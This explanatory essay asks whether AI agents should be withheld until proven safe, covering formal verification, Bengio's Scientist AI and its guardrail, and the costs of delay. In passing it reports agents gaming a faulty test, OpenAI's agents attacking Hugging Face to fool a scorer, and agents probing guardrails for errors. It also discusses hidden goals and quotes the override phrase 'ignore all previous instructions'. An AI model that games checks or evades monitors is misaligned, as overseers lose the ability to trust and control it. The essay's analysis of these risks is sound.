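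AI has quickly become better at writing mathematical proofs. In late 2025, Tegmark reported that AI systems could prove existing code correct in 96 per cent of benchmark tasks, up from 68 per cent a year earlier. Given only a specification and asked to write both the code and the proof, they succeeded in 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean. Those figures are already old. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in September 2026 Claude produced a computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean.

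In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs use). The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, based on the total in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). That is far more than anyone will read, so people have to rely on a program that checks the proofs.

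The libraries already had test programs that fed them large numbers of generated inputs. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements and proved that 239 of the programs would not crash. While doing this, it found and repaired faults that years of testing had missed. One of them, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report.

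The guarantees are much narrower than the proof for seL4, which covers what the system does as well as whether it crashes. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports, and only to programs that do one thing at a time. A proof limited to such programs would not rule out two simultaneous requests getting past the payment gate.

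Anthropic could cover so many libraries partly because "does not crash" means much the same for all of them. Proving that property would not have ruled out the web shop's original bug, since a program can charge a customer twice without crashing. To rule it out, someone has to specify that each order must lead to exactly one charge. Google DeepMind went further with such specifications for Signal, a private messaging app. Its Gemini agents wrote them for Signal's encryption code and then proved that the compiled program meets them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. People laid the groundwork and reviewed the 1 per cent of the code that the agents had flagged.

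A December experiment shows how much attempts to prove code correct depend on the specification. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 software containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that when researchers told the model the rule, it found all 21 by attempting informal proofs that the code was correct. When it had to work out the rule from the code, the same method found only eight. Models are getting better at finding bugs without being told the rule. Using code review instead, Mythos 5 found 11 and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15.

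Verified code is still unusual in everyday software. Yao's May 2026 thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, describes it as too expensive for most production use, though the thesis predates Anthropic's results by five months. The software underneath a verified program can also fail. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error in the part of Lean that runs finished programs, which the proof did not cover. Proof checkers are becoming more reliable, however. When mathematicians confirmed the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, two of the programs they used had been proved unable to accept a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

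### Britain's programme changes course

The UK government's research funding agency, ARIA, gave £59 million to a practical attempt at guaranteed safe AI, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". Such a rule would be a form of withholding agents until they are proven safe.

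In late 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for this purpose and moved its £18 million to general tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary skills. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between, for example, parts of a power grid.

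Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and the new director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will run until the end of 2027 and now focuses on tools, which will be used first in cybersecurity. A call for teams to verify security-critical software, or to attack software that others had verified, closed on 1 July.

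ARIA abandoned its original plan because it had lost confidence in the politics and no longer hoped that developers would keep dangerous models off the open market, not because the mathematics had failed. A gatekeeper is little use against a model that anyone can download. But the change also means the programme will not soon test whether guarantees can cover an agent's behaviour in complicated physical settings. ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for such projects, although it let existing ones finish.

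Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions. A dishonest or careless AI could also do the most damage there. The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated by satisfying a faulty test. Similarly, an agent that writes its own specification could prove a weaker requirement than its developer wanted, and the checker would accept the proof because it would be valid.

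### What a developer could prove today

With current tools, the developer of the invoice agent could reasonably aim to prove that the gate keeps to its daily limit, pays only approved accounts and never pays the same invoice number twice. The developer might also be able to prove that the agent cannot alter the log or read the password that authorises payments. These are all properties of the software around the agent, so the proofs would still hold if the developer replaced the model.

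The developer could not prove that the shop owes every payment the agent makes, or that the agent's emails to suppliers are honest. No one could prove that the agent will not persuade the owner to add a thief's account to the approved list. If it did, the proof about the gate would still hold during the fraud, because every payment would be below the limit and go to an approved account.

The protection that the provable properties give depends on how much the agent can do. If it can act only through the gate, the worst direct loss is £1,000 a day, and the owner may accept that without knowing anything about the agent's goals. The shop's bug-fixing agent, however, needs to edit files, install packages and run new code. A rule that blocked every harmful command would have to distinguish good repairs from bad ones, which is the hard specification problem again.

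Isolation is one of the more promising requirements to prove for such agents, because engineers can state it precisely. A proof that the test machines could not reach each other or the internet would have addressed the failure that let OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face. The proof would have had to cover all the software connecting those machines, and the real equipment would have had to match the proof's assumptions. A proof about a sealed sandbox would not have applied when an outside partner mistakenly gave Claude internet access during tests.

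A law could require mathematical proof that particular limits around an agent hold, and developers of agents with narrow access could comply. Making proofs easier to produce would not by itself let anyone prove that an agent's conduct in the world will be harmless.

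## Could AI that does not act supply most of the benefits?

People lose less by withholding agents if something else can do much of the agents' work. Bengio proposes Scientist AI, a system that estimates how probable statements are and leaves people to act on the answers. His 2023 post only sketched the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail and proves a theorem about its safety, but reports no experiments.

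### From text to probabilities

Language models learn to imitate human writing, and the goals behind it, by predicting the next word. Scientist AI is meant to explain the writing instead. Before training, a program would label every record as either a fact or a communication act. Facts would be direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proved theorems. Everything else would be a communication act, which records only that a particular person wrote particular words at a particular time.

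Suppose a customer emails the web shop to complain that it charged her twice. The record shows only that she wrote this on 3 March, not whether it is true. The bank's log of two payments might be entered as a fact. Nobody has directly observed whether a fault in the shop caused the second payment, so the system treats this as a possible explanation of the records and estimates its probability. Bengio and colleagues require that whenever someone makes a claim, training includes the claim's truth among the possible explanations. This gives the system practice at judging truth even in fields where nearly all the data are things people have said.

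The sorting may be the hardest part to build. Bengio and colleagues say what it must achieve but give no algorithm. They also do not want to start from an existing language model, because it has already learned to imitate people. The full design would therefore need expensive training from scratch.

The component that LawZero would train on the sorted records is a neural network called the predictor. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement once all the evidence has been taken into account. For the double charges, suppose there are only two theories, with invented probabilities. Before looking at the logs, the owner thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that customers are clicking the button twice and a 20 per cent chance that the payment company is resending requests. The logs then show two charges a minute apart. That pattern would turn up 5 per cent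 of the time if customers were double-clicking and 60 per cent of the time if the payment company were resending. The probability of the resending theory becomes

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 75 per cent.

The owner asks whether disabling the button after one click would stop the double charges. If the chance that it would is 90 per cent under the clicking theory and 10 per cent under the resending theory, the overall chance is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 10, or 30 per cent.

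Because a real predictor could not list every theory, it would learn to estimate the final probability directly. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, would propose a set of intermediate statements, such as "the payment company resends requests when its network is slow". The predictor would estimate how likely each statement was, and the system would average over several sets. People could then read the statements behind an answer.

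Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, meaning that it is calibrated and does not shape its answers to get a result. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor.

### No reward for consequences

A system that makes predictions can also improve its score by changing the world to match its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, plays for Brazil and throws the game. To prevent this, LawZero would train the predictor only on a fixed set of past records. Nothing in training may reward a predictor, or select one version over another, because of what happens after it answers. The predictor can still forecast the effects of an answer if someone asks. People can later add the observed effects to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

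This requirement, called consequence invariance, would rule out much of current practice. A company could not reward the predictor for satisfying users or keep the version that sold best.

Even an AI system that only answers questions can influence events, since some forecasts come true because they are published. If customers read that a bank has a 90 per cent chance of collapse, they may withdraw their money and cause the collapse, whereas a forecast of 5 per cent might leave the bank standing. Both forecasts could be accurate once released, so the system's designers need another basis for choosing which to publish. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold around the predictor follow an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm.

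The scaffold also withholds dangerous answers. It has the predictor estimate the chance of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent, but it also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the prediction.

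The published rule compares the odds of harm with and without the answer. If the chance of harm were 1 per cent (an invented figure) without the answer and 30 per cent with it, releasing the answer would multiply the odds by about 42, from 1:99 to 3:7. The scaffold withholds any answer that multiplies the odds by a set factor or more, whereas Bengio's revised 2023 post sets a fixed limit on probability. The published rule can therefore block a small increase in risk and allow a much larger one. With a factor of 1.65, it would block an answer that raised the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent but allow one that raised it from 30 to 35 per cent, which adds fifty times as much risk. Designers would probably want an absolute limit as well.

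The rule also relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe. That is reasonable when someone asks how to make a toxin, but not when a doctor asks about the antidote. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Training involves chance, so it might produce a predictor whose errors all help cause the same disaster. The safety theorem limits the probability of this. The designers first specify a harm, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of that harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answered. These log-odds are calculated from the ideal posterior, so "dangerous" means dangerous as far as anyone could tell from the data.

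Training works by reducing the loss, a measure of how far a predictor's answers are from the ideal ones. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into narrow bands with nearly equal loss and define two quantities:

- *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks with random starting values that nobody has trained yet.
- *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

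At every step of training, the theorem then gives

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

The proof is that, in each band, the dangerous share starts at no more than *R*<sub>shell</sub>, and training multiplies it by no more than *C*<sub>bad</sub>. After training, the share is therefore at most the product of the two in every band, and so also on average over all bands.

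Some invented numbers illustrate how much the bound depends on the two terms. If one untrained predictor in a trillion is dangerous and training can multiply that share by up to 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If training can multiply the share by up to two trillion, the bound is 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

*C*<sub>bad</sub> could be very large, because training is designed to find rare networks. Almost no random network can translate French, yet training finds ones that can. Comparing only predictors with equal loss removes part of this problem, since none of them has an advantage in accuracy. Bengio and colleagues argue that consequence invariance deals with most of the rest. If the effects of a predictor's answers have no influence on training, training could favour dangerous predictors only if danger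 happened to correlate with something that does affect training. This is a good reason to expect *C*<sub>bad</sub> to be modest, but it does not quantify it.

They argue that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. They imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. For 100 users to be severely harmed, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If the errors were independent and each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

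Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. They could be closely linked. A predictor with one mistaken assumption, such as that flattery never harms anyone, might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. The chance of disaster would then be close to the chance that the predictor has that one mistaken assumption.

Bengio and colleagues concede that no one can directly compute either term in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small by searching a band and finding many dangerous predictors, but a search that found none would not confirm the claim, for much the same reason that a clean test record does not show that an agent is safe.

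Another, simpler argument does not need *C*<sub>bad</sub>. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal posterior, and would then be safe if a guardrail run by an ideal predictor would be safe. But this applies only in the limit, and a company has to decide whether to use the predictor it has.

### What the theorem leaves out

The full safety case depends on several assumptions besides the two terms. The main ones are:

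- Nobody has chosen the data so as to steer the system, and its starting probabilities do not favour particular outcomes.
- The sorting program separates facts from claims reliably enough that the network learns what factual statements mean, even in fields with few measurements.
- Nothing in training rewards or selects predictors for the effects of their answers.
- A guardrail run by an ideal predictor would keep the total risk acceptable over a whole deployment.

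The last assumption is needed because the guardrail evaluates answers one at a time, and small risks can add up. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget that each answer would use up part of, but they leave the details to later work.

The theorem does not cover harm from people who use an honest predictor for bad ends, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, hostile inputs, several predictors interacting, or agents built on top of a predictor. In its announcement of the paper, LawZero (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The result could form part of a safety case for a question-answering system, but it would not satisfy a rule that required mathematical proof that a system was safe to use, because nobody can yet supply the numbers the theorem requires.

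### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero's list of research includes no test of a trained Scientist AI. One study on the list found that existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters can detect when someone has disturbed their internal activity, which is relevant to whether models notice that they are in training.

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the laboratory had about 40 staff and had not decided what its product would be. The laboratory's immediate aim was to build a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core parts at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional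 article Be Giant published in November.

The first products may also differ from the design in the paper. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that the laboratory might work with companies such as Cohere to build its method into their models. That would be quicker than training a predictor from scratch. But a language model adapted this way might keep habits it learned by imitating people, and the argument for the full design would not automatically apply to it.

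Until LawZero or someone else builds a Scientist AI, the practical alternatives for a government that withholds agents are chatbots and supervised agents.

### A guardrail for agents

Scientist AI could also make agents safer by checking their actions. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates how likely it is to cause harm, and the software connecting the two blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Bengio and colleagues accept that the combined system is an agent, even though Scientist AI alone is not.

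Suppose the web shop's bug-fixing agent tries to install a package. The predictor estimates a 95 per cent chance that the package is genuine, in which case the risk of serious harm is 0.01 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance that someone has tampered with it, in which case the risk is 40 per cent. The weighted average is about 2 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 5 per cent would allow the installation. A more cautious guardrail could use the highest risk given by any plausible theory, for instance any with a probability of at least 1 per cent. Here that risk is 40 per cent, so the guardrail would block the package. This protects better against errors in the probabilities of the theories, but it also blocks more harmless actions.

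Blocking an action can also be unsafe. If the agent is halfway through moving the shop's database to a new server, stopping it could leave the site broken. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail for agents needs a cautious default. In this case, the default might be to restore the old server, but someone has to design such defaults for each kind of work.

A larger difficulty is that an agent may search for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful proposal in 1,000. If the agent can try 5,000 independent variations, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99 per cent. The safety theorem gives no protection against this, because its central idea is that nothing in training drives a search for dangerous errors, and an agent trying to get past the guardrail would search for them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how a scorer worked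 so that they could fool it, and they might have treated a guardrail the same way. Designers could limit the number of attempts, or stop an agent after its first seriously harmful proposal.

Bengio has said that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. At its launch, LawZero planned to demonstrate the method on a smaller scale, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. Until someone funds that training, a guardrail could help against ordinary mistakes and known kinds of attack, but it would be weakest against the most capable agents.

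### Would tools lose to agents?

Researchers debated whether AI should be a tool or an agent long before LawZero existed. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that AI confined to computation will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AI that acts. Agents earn more because they don't have to wait for people. They can also learn more, because choosing which data to collect or which calculation to run next is itself a kind of action, and a system can improve at it with practice.

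The commercial half of this argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point about today's AI companies, which build agents because their users want them. Because agents earn more, companies are unlikely to give them up voluntarily, which is a reason for a law if the danger is great enough. But agents' higher earnings do not show that tools are of little use.

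The claim about learning is less certain. Defenders of tools reply that models get most of their intelligence from predicting fixed data, and that agents mainly put this intelligence to use. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a system can also design experiments without being an agent, because it needs only probabilities to work out which experiment would be most informative. In the web shop, the owner could turn off the payment company's resending for a day. The double charges should stop if resending causes them and continue if double-clicking does. A customer survey would not help if its results would be the same under both theories. A short program could rank the possible experiments by how much each is expected to shift the probabilities, and the owner would decide which to run.

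The 2026 design for Scientist AI also lets it use search and calculation tools solely to improve its answer to the current question. This narrows the gap with agents on research tasks, but it does not help a customer who wants the AI to do the work itself.

### A predictor with a loop around it

A few lines of code can turn a predictor, or any other system that answers questions, into an agent. The code has the predictor rate possible actions and then carries out the one rated highest, so the predictor needs no goal of its own.

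Bengio and colleagues also argue that people could in principle use the predictor to recover the next-word probabilities of an ordinary language model. They mention this to show that sorting the data loses no information. But it also means someone could use an honest predictor to build a chatbot that imitates people and has the drives the design was supposed to avoid.

Even without a malicious owner, a tool might recommend being turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a system asked for the best plan will consider all its owner's resources, and one of the most effective may be the system itself. The best plan could then be to let it act. People could refuse, but they would be rejecting the plan they had reason to think would work best.

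LawZero proposes to keep any agency in code that people can read and audit. This is an advantage over an agent whose goals are hidden in billions of parameters. It would help against misalignment in which a system learns the wrong goal, but not the kind in which its owner states the wrong one. For example, a scaffold told only to stop double charges might still switch off the checkout page. A guardrail could catch the error if its designers had counted lost sales as a harm.

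*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises a different worry, that non-agentic systems that plan well would make later agents more dangerous. It argues that if people are going to build agents anyway, it may be better to build them early, before such planners become very strong. This argument is weaker now that agents are in wide use, because holding back non-agentic tools would no longer make the first agents arrive sooner. But a strong predictor is still a useful component for anyone who wants to build an agent, so a law that withheld agents would have to control how people use predictors. That would be much harder if a predictor's parameters were published.

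### Misuse and hidden knowledge

An early critic of Bengio's 2023 post objected that people with bad aims could still misuse an AI scientist, even though it may remove the problem of aligning AI with people. A system that can explain how to cure a disease may also be able to explain how to cause one. The critic suspected that agents might even be safer on balance if a system of incentives kept them from gaining too much power.

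The guardrail partly answers this objection. LawZero also expects some familiar tricks to fail, because the system would treat "ignore all previous instructions" as something that someone wrote rather than as a command. But a user could split a dangerous question into twenty harmless ones and ask them from different accounts, and the guardrail can take earlier questions into account only if the scaffold connects them. An owner with bad aims could also remove the guardrail. The objection is a strong argument against treating non-agentic AI as safe for everyone to have, but a weaker argument for agents, since people can misuse those too and an agent does much of the work for a criminal.

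Another objection is that a model may contain knowledge that its answers do not express. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge". For example, the model might detect a pattern typical of tampering in a software package but still report a low risk because none of its stated explanations mentions that pattern. A guardrail that used the reported figure would then approve the package.

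Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to put its reasons into words, and that training penalises reasons whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. A plausible but false explanation would therefore usually increase the loss. They admit that this only partly solves the problem, because the network could contain beliefs that it cannot express as statements. In the worst case, part of the network would pursue a goal of its own while giving coherent explanations. They argue that such a network would have to make many coordinated errors and would therefore be rare. This argument again depends on *R*<sub>shell</sub> and *C*<sub>bad</sub>, which nobody has measured.

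### How much of the benefit needed agents?

Mathematics looks like the best case for AI that does not act, since what it produces is knowledge. In mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution with very little computation. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that methods that generate and score large numbers of candidates have improved results on problems that had been open for decades. A simple loop can generate and score candidates with access only to the checker.

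Longer proofs are less clear-cut. When Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, no person could have approved each step, so it was working as an agent. But this work requires little more than writing text and running a proof checker. LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system is able to do), and treats each as a matter of degree. A proof-writing agent can be highly intelligent and goal-directed while having very few affordances. A rule that withheld agents with open internet access, but allowed them in a sealed environment with a proof checker, could keep most of the benefit in mathematics.

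Biomedicine depends more on the physical world. According to Zitnik, AI systems have proposed several findings that laboratories then confirmed, but each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In the approach Zitnik describes, AI keeps reviewing hypotheses as results arrive, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. This resembles Bengio's division of labour. But Zitnik also wants systems that reason over days or months and learn from the results of experiments. Scientist AI could use those results as new data, but LawZero could not reward it for making an experiment succeed.

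How much human approval delays a project depends on how quickly the work moves. If a research project consists of 20 month-long experiments and scientists spend a day considering each one, approval adds about 3 per cent to the project's length. A software agent fixing a bug, however, might run 2,000 commands in a night. Approving them at 30 seconds each would take a programmer nearly 17 hours, in which time the programmer could have fixed the bug without the agent.

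A study of AI research suggests that agents are more useful for carrying out work than for having ideas. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that Peter Kirgis of Princeton University and colleagues gave leading agents the central questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. These are only two cases, from July, and newer models may do better. Still, the agents succeeded at the engineering, which a non-agentic system would have needed people to do.

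AI that does not act could plausibly supply much of the benefit for research, especially if the rules allowed automated search in sealed environments. It could supply far less of what businesses now buy agents for. The web shop's owner might get an excellent explanation of the double charges and a tested fix, but would still need someone to install it.

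## Would withholding agents cost more than it saves?

AI that does not act can do only part of what agents do, so withholding agents means losing some of their benefits. Opponents of the rule think this loss would exceed the harm it prevented. They also argue that developers could never meet the standard, and that the rule would mainly benefit the largest AI companies.

### What people would lose by waiting

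The most direct loss would be the work agents already do. Under a strict rule, for example, Claude might not have repaired the old faults in software libraries that Anthropic reported in October.

The total is hard to estimate. The McKinsey and EY surveys show how widely organisations use agents, but an organisation can adopt an agent that saves it nothing. Companies that sell agents also have reason to exaggerate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, questioned one such claim and argued for independent evaluation.

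The largest estimates of the harm from delay concern AI that does not exist yet. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

On Bostrom's figures, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, that would rise to about 1,400 years. Suppose launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching it then increases life expectancy if

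(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This compares launching now with never launching. A rule that withholds AI until it is safe is a decision to wait, so Bostrom's model of timing is more relevant. In its simplest version, safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, and the wait that maximises life expectancy is

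*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is negative, the best wait is zero.

Suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent. If safety work removes 20 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about seven years. At 90 per cent a year, the wait is less than two years. At only 1 per cent, the best choice is to launch immediately, because people would die during the wait while the risk hardly changed.

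Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent, a year. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year. In fact 170,000 people die each day, which comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76 per cent of the world's population. Most people are not close to death, so a short delay would lead to fewer deaths than the model implies. If safety work removes 20 per cent of the risk a year, the model favours some delay once the initial risk exceeds about 10 per cent. With the actual death rate, that threshold falls to roughly 3 per cent.

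In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom raises the more basic objection that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Many of them care about future generations, and few would accept a large chance of everyone dying in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Haggstrom also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that important factors outside his analysis would also affect which timing is best. In 2003 he had argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk to humanity's future.

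Bostrom's conclusion is also closer to some forms of withholding than his 97 per cent figure suggests. He favours building the technology quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years, while researchers study the finished system. A rule that let developers study an agent in confinement would allow this, though a ban on building would not. He also finds it better to base the launch date on test results than to fix it in advance. The main disagreement is about what to do if safety research stalls. In Bostrom's model, slow progress is usually a reason to stop waiting, whereas an "unless proven safe" rule would continue the wait.

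### A standard that nobody can meet

If no developer can prove that an agent is safe, a rule requiring proof is a ban. Critics often add that no complex technology has met such a standard. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, compares approval of AI models to US approval of drugs and aircraft, which he says takes "years".

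Sacks is roughly right about the time. New aircraft designs commonly take several years to certify. The US drug regulator aims to decide on most new drugs within about a year of receiving an application, but companies usually spend several years on trials first.

The examples of drugs and aircraft also support the claim that approval does not prove safety. Regulators approve drugs with serious side effects if the benefits are large enough, and they had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. But drugs and aircraft do reach the market, so a requirement to show safety first amounts to a ban only if no one can meet the standard.

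Even a standard that developers can meet may be too strict if it doesn't account for what the agent would replace. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, point to resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the web shop's programmer breaks the checkout in one repair out of 200 and the bug-fixing agent does so in one out of 500. If agents were allowed only one failure in a million repairs, the shop would have to keep relying on the programmer, who breaks the checkout more often.

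Comparing agents with people works only if their failures are of the same kind. A programmer cannot make the same mistake in 10,000 shops in one night, and is unlikely to attack another company's servers to get a passing mark. A regulator could reasonably use the comparison for ordinary mistakes but set a stricter limit for failures that could spread or be irreversible.

Bostrom thinks a rule that allows AI once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that the standards could be hard to specify precisely. He also warns that a temporary pause could become permanent. If the decision-makers are always healthy enough to benefit from waiting a little longer, they may postpone the launch each time it comes due.

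The objection is decisive against a rule that demands mathematical proof of everything an agent might do, but it is much weaker against Bengio's December 2023 request for evidence that a system is "sufficiently safe", because a developer could in principle supply such evidence.

### Faults that appear only in use

Some faults do not appear until people use a system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool that the hospital software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

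The example is good evidence against relying on a developer's own tests, but it does not show that general release is the best way to find faults. A trial in a few hospitals, where doctors still made their own diagnoses, could have revealed the same problem while fewer patients depended on the tool. The argument therefore supports staged trials over both confinement and immediate general release.

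Developers can also learn a lot from a finished system without releasing it. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress to come soon after the first sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then examine it directly and use its abilities in their own work. This supports letting developers build such a system more than it supports letting them sell it.

Users also have to learn how to supervise agents, and laboratories cannot do that learning for them. A shop owner who has used a clumsy agent may have learned to keep backups and set spending limits. If agents were withheld for five years while chips and algorithms kept improving, the owner's first agent might be far more capable, and the owner would have no experience supervising one. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. The risk is greatest if all agents are withheld, and much smaller if people can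 keep using weak ones.

James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, argues in The Blaze (2026) that the year's break-ins left developers with specific tasks, such as isolating test environments and restricting access, and that they can do this work while building more capable systems. This is plausible for containment failures but less convincing for agents that learn to hide misbehaviour, because developers cannot fix faults they have not detected.

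### Preparing to absorb failures

Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks, and regard alignment as only one of many defences.

For the web shop, resilience might mean daily backups, a limit on refunds and a quick way to restore the previous version of the site. With these in place, the shop might lose an hour's sales to a faulty repair at midnight instead of going out of business. These measures work whether the damage comes from an agent, a tired programmer or a thief. They also help against agents that no regulator has approved, which is important to Kapoor and colleagues because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

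*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observed that many approaches to AI risk try to change how developers build AI capabilities or make them available. It instead proposed a repeating cycle for society to adapt to those capabilities.

Resilience cannot undo every harm. A backup can restore deleted records, but it cannot make private records secret again after an agent has copied them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues against restrictions on releases but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to fund resilience. If a government rejects a rule on agents because it considers resilience better, and then does not fund resilience, it will have neither protection in place.

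Kapoor and colleagues take AI's potential seriously, but they expect it to transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials remain slow. They want to make testing faster and more efficient.

If they are right, withholding agents may do less harm than Bostrom's argument implies. When promising drugs are already waiting for trials, a year without agents to discover more would delay cures by less than a year. The same obstacles may do less to slow harm from agents. A new treatment needs trials, doctors and manufacturers, but OpenAI's agents needed only a few days and an internet connection to attack Hugging Face.

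Kapoor and colleagues also accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. A government could therefore withhold the most dangerous agents for a limited period and use that time to strengthen hospitals, banks and software.

### Who benefits from a costly rule?

Sacks described the plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in November as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The plan includes outside audits and government power to block releases. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

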